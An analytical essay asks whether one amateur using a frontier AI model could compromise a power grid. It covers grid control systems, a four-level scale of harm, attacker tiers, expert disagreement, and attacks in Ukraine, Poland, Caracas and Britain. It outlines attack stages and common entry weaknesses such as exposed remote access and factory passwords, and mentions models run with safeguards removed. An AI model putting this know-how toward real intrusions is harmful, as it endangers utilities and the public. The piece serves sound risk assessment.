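# Could a teenager with a frontier AI model compromise a power grid?

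## How a power grid is controlled and what compromising it would mean

A power grid is the network of power plants, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that brings electricity to homes and businesses. Computers monitor and operate much of this equipment, so someone who breaks into the right computers can, in principle, turn off the power. Intruders did so in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Security experts have mostly treated such attacks as work for governments. Knake judged in *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, a Council on Foreign Relations memorandum, that disrupting the American grid would take months of planning, significant resources and a team with many kinds of expertise.

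AI has put that judgement in question. Frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, can write software, look for security flaws and work through long computing tasks by themselves. If a model can supply the expertise, perhaps the team is no longer necessary, and one teenager could do what used to take a state. That depends a good deal on what "compromising a power grid" means, which can be anything from reading a utility's email to blacking out a region for days.

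### Generation, transmission and distribution

GAO's *Electricity Grid Cybersecurity* (2021), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, divides the grid into three functions. Power plants generate electricity, the transmission system carries it over long distances at high voltage, and distribution systems deliver it to customers at lower voltage. National Grid's *Where does electricity come from?*, a utility's guide for the public, compares transmission to highways and distribution to local roads. Lines meet at substations, which contain transformers that change the voltage and circuit breakers, heavy switches that connect or disconnect a line.

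No single computer runs the US power grid. The grid has more than 7,300 power plants, nearly 160,000 miles of high-voltage line and 145 million customers, according to EIA's *U.S. electric system is made up of interconnections and balancing authorities* (2016), a summary by the government's energy statistics agency. Knake counts 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations. In the lower 48 states, the lines form three large networks, the Eastern, Western and Texas interconnections, and only limited amounts of power pass between them.

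Power lines store almost no electricity, so generators have to produce as much power as customers are using at each moment. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, describes each interconnection as one large machine. All its generators turn in step, and their speed determines the frequency of the current, normally 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz. The generators slow down and the frequency falls if customers draw more power than the plants supply, and the frequency rises if supply exceeds demand. Operators can therefore tell from the frequency whether the whole interconnection is in balance, and NERC treats a near-normal frequency as a basic sign of the system's health.

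Small mismatches between supply and demand happen all the time and mostly correct themselves. Electric motors use less energy when the frequency drops, and most generators have a governor, a speed control that feeds in more energy when the machine slows. NERC compares the grid to a water tank that pumps fill and customers drain, with frequency as the water level. In addition to these automatic reactions, balancing authorities, most of them utilities, match supply and demand in their own portions of the grid by adjusting power plants and trading with their neighbours. EIA warns that a severe enough imbalance can lead to local or even wide-area blackouts.

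Opening a breaker on a local line cuts power to the customers on that line but barely changes the grid's frequency. To black out a region, an attacker has to upset the balance between supply and demand by more than the rest of the grid can make up. The larger the interconnection, the less the frequency drops when any one plant is lost.

### The control centre, the substation and the devices between them

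NIST, the US standards agency, defines operational technology (OT) in its 2023 security guide as programmable systems that interact with the physical world or manage devices that do. A utility has both OT and information technology (IT), which means its office computers, email and business networks.

To disconnect a line, an operator gives the order on a screen in the control centre. A control server sends the order by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite to a small computer at the substation, which opens the breaker. Sensor readings travel back to the control centre, so a few people in one room can watch a large territory in near real time. Power plants have their own control systems, which exchange data with the control centre so that output follows demand.

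The small computer at the far end is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), which runs industrial machinery in a repeating cycle. As *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the PLC reads the sensors, runs its program on those readings together with stored values and the operator's settings, sends commands to the equipment, and starts again. The sensors register how the equipment responds, and the next cycle takes that into account. Because the cycle keeps running, it may well undo a change that someone makes to a value inside the PLC.

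Protective relays measure conditions on a line or machine and trip a breaker when those conditions leave safe limits, for example when too much current flows or the frequency strays too far. NIST notes that devices of this type usually have local programming and can act without instructions from the control centre. Taking over the operators' screens therefore does not by itself give an intruder control of the relays, which will still disconnect equipment before it burns out. But each disconnection also removes a line or a generator from the grid, and if the imbalance is already large, one trip can lead to the next, causing a cascading blackout.

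Early control systems ran in isolation, and their designers gave little thought to hackers. Utilities have since connected many of them to business networks and added remote access so that engineers can maintain distant sites without driving to them and managers can get better data. These links may also let an intruder in the office network reach the equipment. NIST's guide recommends firewalls, a buffer network that stops traffic from passing directly between the office and control networks, gateways that let data flow in only one direction, and separate accounts and passwords for OT. If a utility has built these barriers well, a stolen office password gives an intruder access to the office network and little else.

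### Four levels of harm

Since so much depends on how far an intruder gets, it helps to fix a scale.

1. Entry to a utility's office network. The intruder can read email, steal files or lock computers for ransom, while the power equipment keeps running.
2. Disturbance of one device or one small site. Operators lose contact with a substation, say, or a small generator stops. Few customers notice, or none.
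3. A local outage of hours, affecting thousands to hundreds of thousands of customers. The 2015 attack in Ukraine, which cut off about 225,000, belongs here.
4. A regional blackout lasting days. The usual yardstick is the blackout of 2003 in the north-eastern part of North America, an accident and not an attack. Knake gives its size as fifty million people without power for four days and its cost as $4 billion to $10 billion.

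The steps differ greatly in scale. The 2003 blackout affected roughly a hundred times as many people as the Ukrainian attack, even allowing for the fact that utilities count customers by account and not by person, and it lasted days instead of hours.

A headline that reads "hacked the grid" can refer to any of the four levels, because "the grid" may mean a company, its machinery or the supply of electricity. In March 2019, according to GAO's report, an attacker used known flaws in an internet-connected firewall to make it reboot repeatedly over ten hours. A utility serving parts of California, Utah and Wyoming lost communication between its control centre and remote sites for about five minutes in all. GAO describes a communications outage, not a power outage, and classes it as "loss of visibility", a type of harm that can leave the physical process untouched. This is a mild level 2 event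 on the scale above, but a headline could accurately say that a hacker had disrupted the power grid in three western states.

Official counts should be read with the same care. Knake writes that utilities reported three cyber incidents to the US Department of Energy in 2016, none of which affected customers. That year, 41 weather events cut off power to 5.2 million customers. There is less evidence about the largest outages an attack could cause. For attacks on distribution systems, GAO found that federal agencies and industry did not clearly understand how large those outages could be.

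### Who the teenager is

"Teenager" in the question means one person of any age with ordinary computer skills, no training in industrial systems, no team and at most about $1,000 to spend. Some real teenagers fall outside this definition because they have spent years breaking into networks.

A common scale for rating attackers is the set of five "operational capacity" tiers that RAND (2024), an American research organisation, devised for a report on protecting AI models from theft. Each tier describes an operation by the people, time and money behind it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions.

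| Tier | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional knowledge of information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
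| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from various professions, with state resources | One year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The OC3 figures for people, time and money describe criminal groups. Insiders with far fewer resources also qualify as OC3 because they start with access that outsiders lack.

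The teenager sits at OC1 or slightly below it. The budget matches, but OC1 assumes some professional knowledge of security, which the teenager lacks. The only resource the teenager may have more of is time, since a school holiday is longer than the several days OC1 assumes. The skilled seventeen-year-old is closer to OC2. RAND presents the tiers as thresholds along a continuum, and they rate operations rather than people. The same person might therefore run a more capable operation with an AI model than without one, a difference researchers call uplift.

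In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted attacks and assigned each an attacker tier. They placed both infrastructure scenarios, sabotage of a small facility and of a large one, at OC4. They excluded OC1 attacks on critical infrastructure, reasoning that hobby hackers generally cannot carry them out. If they are right, a serious attack on the grid would take a hundred times as many people and ten thousand times as much money as the teenager has. But they chose which scenarios to model before calculating what AI adds. Their choice reflects what security experts considered normal without AI, so it cannot settle whether a frontier model changes that.

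It also concerns sabotage, so it applies to levels 2 to 4. Level 1 looks different because the specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated several ways into an organisation as feasible even for OC1 attackers, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tricking employees. These work mainly because the defender has made a mistake. The ratings concern AI developers, not utilities, but electricity companies also have passwords and employees that attackers could target.

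### What an attacker has to complete

An attack that reaches the power supply broadly has five stages: getting access, moving towards the OT network, understanding the physical process, causing an effect, and making the effect last.

Access means a foothold, the intruder's first working entry into some part of the network, usually the office side. An intruder who stops there has reached level 1. To move on to OT, the intruder must usually find a way through whatever separates the two networks. However, *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a tentative forum post that models attacks on the grid, points out that many organisations mistakenly leave control systems reachable from the internet. An attacker who finds one can skip a stage, but gains only whatever that one device controls, which may be very little.

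Then the intruder has to understand what the equipment does, and ordinary hacking experience helps less with that. GAO observes that attacks on industrial control systems may require unusual knowledge, partly because even IT professionals are often unfamiliar with the software. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a pump command that may have a readable name on one PLC but only a numbered slot on another. Without a map of the installation, an intruder has to guess which numbers matter.

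Changing a value in a PLC may have little or no physical effect. The process may not use that value, the PLC's own program may overwrite it a moment later, or the machinery may respond too weakly to matter. Zhou and colleagues therefore separately score access to a controller, a change to a value that the process uses, and a sustained physical effect. Even a real effect may be brief, because relays trip, operators notice, and crews drive out to close breakers by hand. *Electric Grid Cyberattack* estimates that operators can usually restore power within 24 hours, even after a cascading blackout. Replacing damaged equipment can take much longer, because large transformers and generators take months to manufacture and few spares exist.

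Murray and colleagues treat an attack as a chain in which every stage has to succeed, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Under this assumption, an attacker with a 50 percent chance at each of five stages, given success at the earlier ones, would succeed about 3 percent of the time. If the chance at each stage were 90 percent, the overall chance would be 59 percent. But if it were 90 percent at four stages and 1 percent at the fifth, the overall chance would be below 1 percent. An AI model that is very good at breaking into office networks but useless with industrial equipment would therefore leave the teenager at level 1.

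The chain gives the odds for one attempt by one person. RAND's 2024 report likewise rates the likelihood that a single operation succeeds, and notes that the likelihood of at least one success is higher if many people try. If each attempt had a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, since teenagers who rely on the same model would tend to get stuck at the same stage, so the actual figure would be lower.

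## Three expert answers to the question

Experts disagree about how much harm a teenager with a frontier model could do to a power grid. Some think AI has removed the barrier that kept amateurs away from power grids. Others think the grid is still out of reach. A middle group expects small disruptions but no large blackouts. All three groups are responding to a fear that long predates the models.

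### From laptops to frontier models

In 2015 the American television journalist Ted Koppel published *Lights Out*, a best-seller about a cyberattack that leaves the country dark for months. Its jacket called a laptop "the only necessary weapon". *Hackers Can't Cause Crippling Blackouts, Expert Says*, a Tom's Guide report from a 2019 security conference, cites this and other scares of the period. In July 2018 a New York Times opinion piece imagined hackers returning America to the Stone Age, and later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had reached the control rooms of US utilities. Tom's Guide considers the Journal's story mistaken because it relied on old information that officials had reviewed in a presentation.

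In *Hackers will use AI to orchestrate worldwide cyberattacks* (November 2023), Kundur, chair of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Toronto, predicted malware that could explore an infrastructure network and attack it without outside direction. Kundur expected "far more assaults" as a result, but thought nation states were the likely builders of such malware.

The warnings became more urgent in 2026. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, said of AI's effect on hacking that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* reported that US officials warned in August that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in critical infrastructure, during a wave of attacks on American water systems. Around the same time, the Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers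 had broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days.

On 27 August OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, with more than 100 signatories. They included its competitors Anthropic and Google, the security firm CrowdStrike, and Visa and Mastercard. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* gives a later count of more than 150. The letter begins, "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." The signatories expected AI-enabled attacks to become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and they named hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet as at risk.

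The letter does not name the power grid or mention amateurs. Most of it is a list of things to do, such as fixing the worst known weaknesses, paying for security at utilities that cannot afford it and giving defenders access to capable models. The signatories thought AI could leave everyone more secure if defenders moved first. However, Sabin (2026), in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, noted that the letter contained no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. The letter is good evidence that a large part of the industry expects more attacks, but it provides little evidence about whether a teenager could compromise a grid.

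### AI removes the barrier

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, makes the boldest version of this case. It describes critical infrastructure, including power grids, as "more fragile than it may appear". According to the paper, only states and highly skilled operatives then had the expertise to sabotage it, but AI "could democratize this capability" because a program can search for flaws without tiring, adapt when defenders respond and attack many targets at once. Individuals might then cause disruption that previously took a government.

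They also doubt that defenders can keep up by using the same AI. Software companies fix flaws by issuing patches, which a web browser installs within days. A utility often can't do the same because its systems have to run without interruption, the company that wrote the software has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. Known flaws can therefore stay open for years or even decades. With AI, "even novice adversaries" could automate the search for them, and an attacker needs to find only one that the utility has overlooked.

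This asymmetry matters most when an attacker is trying to get in. The defender has another chance to stop the attack at each later stage, so the argument from patch lag is much stronger for level 1 than for a blackout. Hendrycks and colleagues were also making a forecast and reported no test of a novice.

Industrial security specialists have tried to fill this gap, arguing that the need for expertise no longer protects the equipment itself. Utilities used to benefit from "security through obscurity", meaning that their machinery was so unfamiliar that few hackers bothered to learn it. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, interviewed several people who think this protection is disappearing. Harry Thomas, founder of the industrial security firm Frenos, said that AI can give hackers knowledge they might once have needed from an engineer who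 understood the system. Samuel Linares, who leads industrial security at the consultancy Accenture, went furthest, saying that with the new models "even someone that doesn't know anything about OT [operational technology]" could get guidance for "very dangerous things".

Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security gave Alspach an economic reason. There may be only a dozen copies of some control systems in the world, so it was rarely worth a hacker's time to spend months learning one. Now, Wieczorek said, the work takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM", and an attacker can discard it after one use.

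Wieczorek's figure is a remark from an interview, not a measurement. Linares's claim is hard to assess because it leaves open how the person who knows nothing about OT got into the OT network. A model that guides someone who is already inside has removed one barrier, but the others may remain. Frenos has tested part of the claim. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported in October that three of the ten models Frenos tried produced attack plans in about 90 percent of attempts. These were only written plans, based on information about the target that the researchers had supplied. Steve Swick, formerly the top security executive at the utility American Electric Power, was still alarmed and described "a clock that is moving faster than we've ever seen".

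The most authoritative support comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency. On 1 December 2026, after two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off had broken into a simulated company network, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a statement by Peter Haigh. The agency concluded that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to further quotations from the statement in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), an IT news article, the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's own security standards. It considered any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

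The NCSC wrote that the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and it expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks. Its statement concerns company networks, which puts it at level 1. Electricity companies have such networks and should take the warning seriously, but the NCSC did not conclude that an intruder could go on from there to turn off the power.

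### The grid remains out of reach

The best-known statement of the opposite view predates capable AI models. Selena Larson, then an analyst at the American industrial security company Dragos, argued at the 2019 conference that Tom's Guide covered that hackers could not easily black out North America. She said even a destructive incident at one site would take "highly tailored" tools and operations, and it "would not effectively scale". American power plants use different hardware and software. Many are at least partly cut off from the internet and from each other, and their owners have already done a fair amount to harden them.

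Larson's example was the malware that Russian hackers used in Ukraine in 2016. Its makers had spent months or years planning and had built it for one particular site, so they could not easily have used it elsewhere, even in Ukraine. Larson added that engineers have always designed the grid to limit how long blackouts last and how far they spread. Larson considered squirrels, cats and raccoons a much larger threat than hackers because they had caused hundreds of local outages.

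Larson was mainly denying level 4. The Ukrainian attacks had already shown that a state could reach level 3, and Larson did not dispute that. Larson's case rests on two claims, one about tailoring and one about segmentation, and AI affects them differently. Tailoring an attack to each plant takes labour. If Wieczorek is even roughly right about the price of that labour, the differences between a country's power plants are less of an obstacle than they were in 2019. Segmentation comes from how engineers have laid out the lines, breakers and relays, so cheaper hacking does not change it.

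Tailoring an attack takes information as well as labour, and the need for information may be the better argument in 2026. Kundur expected AI to be slower at learning to attack infrastructure than at learning to write essays, because there is far less data on how infrastructure operates. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but utilities' wiring diagrams and settings are still mostly not on the internet. A related prediction appears in a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. If attackers and defenders both have good AI for finding software flaws, the advantage will go to whoever is better at the things where people still add something, such as niche skills and "cyber-physical operations", meaning attacks that work through machinery.

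More recently, in September 2026, Dragos's chief executive, Robert M. Lee, set out the company's position in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*. Lee (2026) writes that "defense is doable" and that the talent and technology to secure complex industrial systems exist. As evidence, he reports that industrial companies that monitored their OT networks thoroughly contained ransomware in an average of five days, against 42 days for the industry as a whole. His examples of serious attackers are experienced groups that work slowly. One spent months mapping the control systems of American infrastructure, and another, the group behind the Ukrainian blackouts, has had a decade of practice.

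Still, Lee is far less reassuring than Larson. He believes that hackers are already inside industrial networks whose owners aren't looking for them, and worries that utilities are adding AI to their control systems faster than they can check it. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior official at the US Department of Energy, takes a similarly mixed view. In March 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach of the grid, and credited utilities and government agencies. But Fitzsimmons thought it likely that intruders were already waiting in the office networks of critical infrastructure, and he worried about small rural utilities where one person does all the IT. Both were thinking of attacks by governments, and neither says the grid is out of reach. The argument that a teenager couldn't compromise it has to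 rest on how much time and practice the known attackers needed.

One of Dragos's own products complicates that case. In June the company launched an AI assistant that lets analysts "of all experience levels" ask questions about industrial networks in ordinary language. SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026) gives the shortage of industrial security specialists as one reason for the launch. If AI can make up for defenders' missing expertise, it can presumably do some of the same for attackers. But Dragos's assistant draws on more than ten years of the company's own data and runs inside the customer's network, and a teenager would have neither the data nor the access.

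### Small disruptions but no large blackouts

The experts Axios interviewed in August 2026 take a middle position. They do not think AI has changed how hackers get into utilities, but Diana Kelley of Noma Security said it lowers the "time, cost, and expertise needed to take advantage of weaknesses that already exist". Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks said that attackers might once have had to obtain an industrial device or study its technical manuals before they could target it, and that a model can now do much of that reading for them.

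In this view, the weaknesses matter more than the AI. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace listed three that utilities have struggled with for years: OT that anyone can reach from the internet, equipment that is difficult to patch and "systems that cannot simply be switched off". Doc McConnell, a former official at the US cyber security agency who now works for the security vendor Finite State, told Alspach that much of what happens in industrial systems "does not require anything particularly novel". McConnell expects AI to increase the volume and pace of ordinary attacks, which would bring more utilities within attackers' reach.

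Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, reasons in much the same way. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported in November that Horne had warned Britain could face an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Horne blamed flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find at scale. At the time, experts had seen a surge in flaws found and fixed by software companies, but no matching rise in attacks.

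The recent incidents fit this picture fairly well. In some American towns hackers altered the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The British power plant was out of action for four days, but the Telegraph reported that the attack had "no impact" on the country's wider power supply. That is level 2, and a large grid should be able to lose one plant without wider disruption. Small disruptions are also easier to cause than one might expect. Sabin reported in October that some industrial equipment reacts badly to unexpected traffic or commands, so even a failed attack can interrupt a service. A clumsy amateur might therefore do some damage without understanding the industrial process.

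But these incidents are only limited evidence about what a teenager could do. The Telegraph blamed Iran-backed hackers for the British attack, and Mueller has medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the American ones. Axios notes that suspected Iranian hackers have long studied American infrastructure and its control devices. If AI saved such people months of reading, that doesn't show it could make a beginner equally capable. The claim that large blackouts will stay out of reach is also mostly an inference from the damage so far. None of the experts in the Axios article gives a technical reason why the next attack could not be bigger. Cunningham suggests that state hackers find infrastructure attractive partly because small disruptions are highly visible, so they may not have been trying to cause more damage.

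### Who sells security products

Nearly all the specialists quoted here work for companies that sell security products (Frenos, Dragos, Nozomi, Noma, Darktrace and Finite State) or security services (Accenture and GuidePoint). Lee's article recommends monitoring designed for OT, which is Dragos's business. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026) was contributed by Siemens Energy, which makes grid equipment. It contrasts the 15 minutes AI needs to exploit a flaw with the months a utility takes to recover, then discusses closing that gap. The August letter asks governments to fund cyber defence and asks security companies to supply it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) reports that the signatories include security vendors. The AI companies that signed also sell the models they want defenders to use.

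This is a reason to discount the more colourful quotations, but it doesn't settle who is right. Dragos was already selling security in 2019, when its analyst told a conference to stop worrying about continental blackouts. Vendors also see inside industrial networks, which few outsiders do. The NCSC, Fitzsimmons and Kundur have no products to sell, and they also disagree with each other. Hendrycks and colleagues have a policy to argue for, since they want governments to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states.

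### Five points of disagreement

The experts mostly accept the same facts about utilities: old equipment, slow patching and too few specialists. They part on five points.

1. **Hacking skill.** Linares believes a model can guide someone who knows nothing. The incidents that Axios covered show at most that AI saves time for people who already know a lot. The disagreement is over whether a frontier model can replace skill or only speed it up.
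2. **Control of physical equipment.** Thomas and Wieczorek think a model can make sense of an unfamiliar industrial system quickly and cheaply. Kundur and the RUSI commentary give reasons to expect this part of an attack to stay difficult for longer than the rest.
3. **The defences of electricity companies.** For Hendrycks and colleagues, slow patching gives attackers a lasting advantage. Lee thinks companies that watch their OT networks can catch intruders in time. Fitzsimmons's utility with one IT worker may not be able to watch anything.
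4. **The step from one site to a large blackout.** Larson called the North American grid "resilient and segmented", while Hendrycks and colleagues consider it fragile. Cheap, tailored attacks on many sites at once would put Larson's claim to a much harder test than any single attack.
5. **Access to capable models.** The models that prompted the NCSC's statement ran without the safeguards that ordinary customers face. The agency expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to reach comparable ability during 2027. Until then, a teenager would have to get past a developer's safeguards or make do with a weaker model.

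## What past attacks on power systems required and achieved

Hackers have turned off the public's electricity in only a few confirmed cases. The best documented happened in Ukraine, where the attackers worked for Russian military intelligence and usually spent months on each operation. In December 2025 intruders stopped a turbine at a Polish power plant, and in the summer of 2026 attackers reached a small British generator and dozens of American water systems. None of these attacks cut off electricity to any household. No amateur is known to have caused a blackout by hacking, perhaps because amateurs can't do it or because hardly any have tried.

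### Ukraine, 2015 to 2022

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the operators' screens at three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. The intruders had entered the companies' office networks at least six months earlier and used the time to learn how the control rooms worked. They also disabled equipment that operators needed to close the breakers remotely, so crews had to drive to the substations and close them by hand. Parts of the control systems were still out of order more than two months later.

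A second attack, on 17 December 2016, caused an outage that started at one substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's electricity use for a little over an hour, until staff restored power by hand. The outage was smaller and shorter than the first, although *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*, an article from the security trade body ASIS International, says the attack had "similar ramifications".

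The second attack was technically more ambitious. The attackers had written malware that could operate breakers by itself, which Larson of Dragos thought had taken months or years of planning. Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also meant to disable protective relays, so that equipment would be damaged when staff restored power. A programming error apparently prevented this. If Dragos is right, a government team that had already caused a blackout still got the most dangerous step wrong, on a target it had chosen and studied. In 2020 the US Department of Justice charged six Russian military intelligence officers, whose group security researchers call Sandworm, over a series of attacks that included both blackouts.

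In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian defenders and the security company ESET found new Sandworm malware aimed at high-voltage substations. Officials said they had stopped it before it could cut off power to about two million people. In October, Sandworm caused an outage on a day when Russia was also firing missiles at Ukraine's infrastructure. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, found that the intruders had access to the control system for up to three months. It did not publish how many customers lost power or for how long.

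The 2016 team had built its own software, but the October attackers relied mainly on software that was already part of the control system. Mandiant thought they might have prepared the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months. Experienced attackers were therefore finding quicker ways to prepare such attacks before capable AI models existed.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, compares the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The attackers demanded no ransom and tried only to destroy.

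The intruders damaged the controllers that link each wind and solar farm to the local grid company. The company lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska thinks the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation. It calculates that the Polish power system would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

The attackers needed little ingenuity to get in, because the farms' remote-access devices could be reached from the internet without two-factor authentication and much of the equipment behind them still had its factory passwords. A simple precaution protected the operators' computer at some sites, where it had a different password from the usual one. The attackers tried to break that password, failed, and left the computer undamaged.

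The attackers had less success at the large heat and power plant. Suspicious activity there began in March 2025, nine months before the attack. Over the following months, intruders stole passwords and looked for industrial control systems, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind the December attack. On 29 December, the attackers released software designed to erase files. The plant's security software detected and stopped it on more than 100 computers, and a modified version failed later that day.

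A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came closer to disruption. Its owner at first blamed an error by maintenance contractors. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026 after an investigation of more than three months, traces the intruders to one of the wind farms. From there they crossed a private mobile-data network that the grid company used to communicate with its sites and entered the plant's OT network directly. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route.

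The intruders explored the plant's network between 18 and 25 December. On the morning of the 29th they stopped several programmable logic controllers and locked the staff out of them, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Starting at about 7:30, operators reset the controllers and loaded backup copies of their programs, while the intruders remained in the network until after 10. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

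Eleven days passed between the first recorded search of the mobile network and the stopped turbine, compared with at least six months in Ukraine in 2015. A teenager could spend eleven days on an attack, but these intruders were also preparing attacks on some 30 other sites at the time, and they may have already known a good deal about such equipment. Even so, they twice failed to log in to the plant's firewall, and they could not connect to some of the motor controls, probably because they had not finished exploring. Stopping a controller also takes less understanding of a plant than making its machinery do something harmful while the screens look normal.

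Investigators disagree about which group was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and hijacked routers largely matched those of a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports that analysts link this group to the FSB, Russia's security service. It also reports that ESET and Dragos had attributed the attack to a different group, Sandworm, with moderate confidence. CERT Polska saw some similarities to Sandworm's earlier tools but considered them too general to settle the matter. On either account, the attackers worked for the Russian state.

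The Polish campaign shows one visible sign of AI use. At the manufacturing company, which the attackers seem to have picked opportunistically, they used a file-destroying script that CERT Polska believes a language model largely wrote. The script contained nonsensical comments, and a method apparently meant to save time made it significantly slower than overwriting each file. The attackers also had a conventionally written program for the same job, which they used at the energy sites. AI was a minor convenience for these professionals, but the case is weak evidence about newer models, which write much better code.

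The table places the Ukrainian and Polish attacks on the four levels of harm.

| Attack | Attacker | Known preparation | Effect and duration | Recovery | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Sandworm (Russian military intelligence) | At least six months inside the networks | About 225,000 customers without power for one to six hours | Crews closed breakers by hand | 3 |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Sandworm | Months or years, in Larson's estimate | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity use lost for just over an hour | Staff restored power by hand | 3 |
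| Ukraine, April 2022 | Sandworm | Unclear | None, according to officials | Defenders removed the malware first | 1 or 2 |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Sandworm | Up to three months inside the control system | Outage of unpublished size and length | Unpublished | Probably 3 |
| Poland, wind and solar farms, December 2025 | Russian state group | At least three weeks at some sites | Grid company lost contact with at least 30 sites, which kept generating | No lost supply to restore | 2 |
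| Poland, large heat and power plant, December 2025 | Russian state group | Possibly nine months | Attempt to erase data, mostly blocked | Security software halted it | 1 |
| Poland, smaller heat and power plant, December 2025 | Russian state group | Eleven days | Turbine stopped briefly, no customers affected | Operators reset controllers and loaded backups | 2 |

Longer preparation did not always lead to more harm. The intruders at the large Polish plant may have had nine months to prepare and achieved less than those at the smaller plant did in eleven days. The defences they faced seem to have mattered more than the preparation time.

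### Caracas, January 2026

Much of Caracas went dark on 3 January 2026, as American forces bombed targets in and around the city and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said that day that the lights were off because of "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking US officer, said Cyber Command was among the organisations that had cleared a path for the raid. The New York Times later cited US officials who attributed the blackout to a cyberattack. They said most residents lost power for a few minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the base where soldiers seized Maduro lost it for up to 36 hours.

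A cyber operation therefore seems likely, but the public evidence is officials' remarks rather than a forensic investigation like the Polish one. Bombs were falling in the same places at the same time, and physical damage could explain the longest outages. If hacking did cause the blackout, it was a level 3 attack by one of the few governments that RAND would put in its top tier, OC5. The case would then show that Russia is not the only state that can do this, but it would not show whether people without state backing can.

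### The British power plant

The British government has confirmed that a cyberattack affected a "small-scale energy generator" and that the wider energy system was never at risk. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, wrote that "nobody lost power" and called the generator "tiny", according to The Jerusalem Post. Officials briefed the heads of energy companies on how to protect their companies.

Most other details come from newspapers. The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026) credits the Telegraph with reporting the four-day shutdown in July and the attackers' links to Iran. The government has not formally blamed anyone. The Financial Times described the site as a peaker, a plant that runs when demand is high or other supply is low. Many British peakers run for only a few hours a week, so the shutdown may have reduced electricity output very little.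 A government source told the Telegraph that the site was "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". The attack was a level 2 event.

The evidence on how much skill the attack took is poor, though this matters most for judging whether a teenager could do the same. Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinion column, calls the attackers' entry "relatively unsophisticated" but gives no source. As of late August, neither the government nor the NCSC had said how the attackers got in.

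The column could well be right. The National (2026) reports that suspicion has fallen on CyberAv3ngers, a group that the US government ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The security company Tenable found that the group had repeatedly broken into small water utilities and rural energy operators, many of which leave PLCs or remote-access tools open to the internet. That is the group's usual method, but nobody has shown that it used it in Britain. Even a simple break-in would not mean the attackers were amateurs. A British parliamentary committee reported in 2025 that Iran spends tens of millions of dollars on hacking groups, each with hundreds of people.

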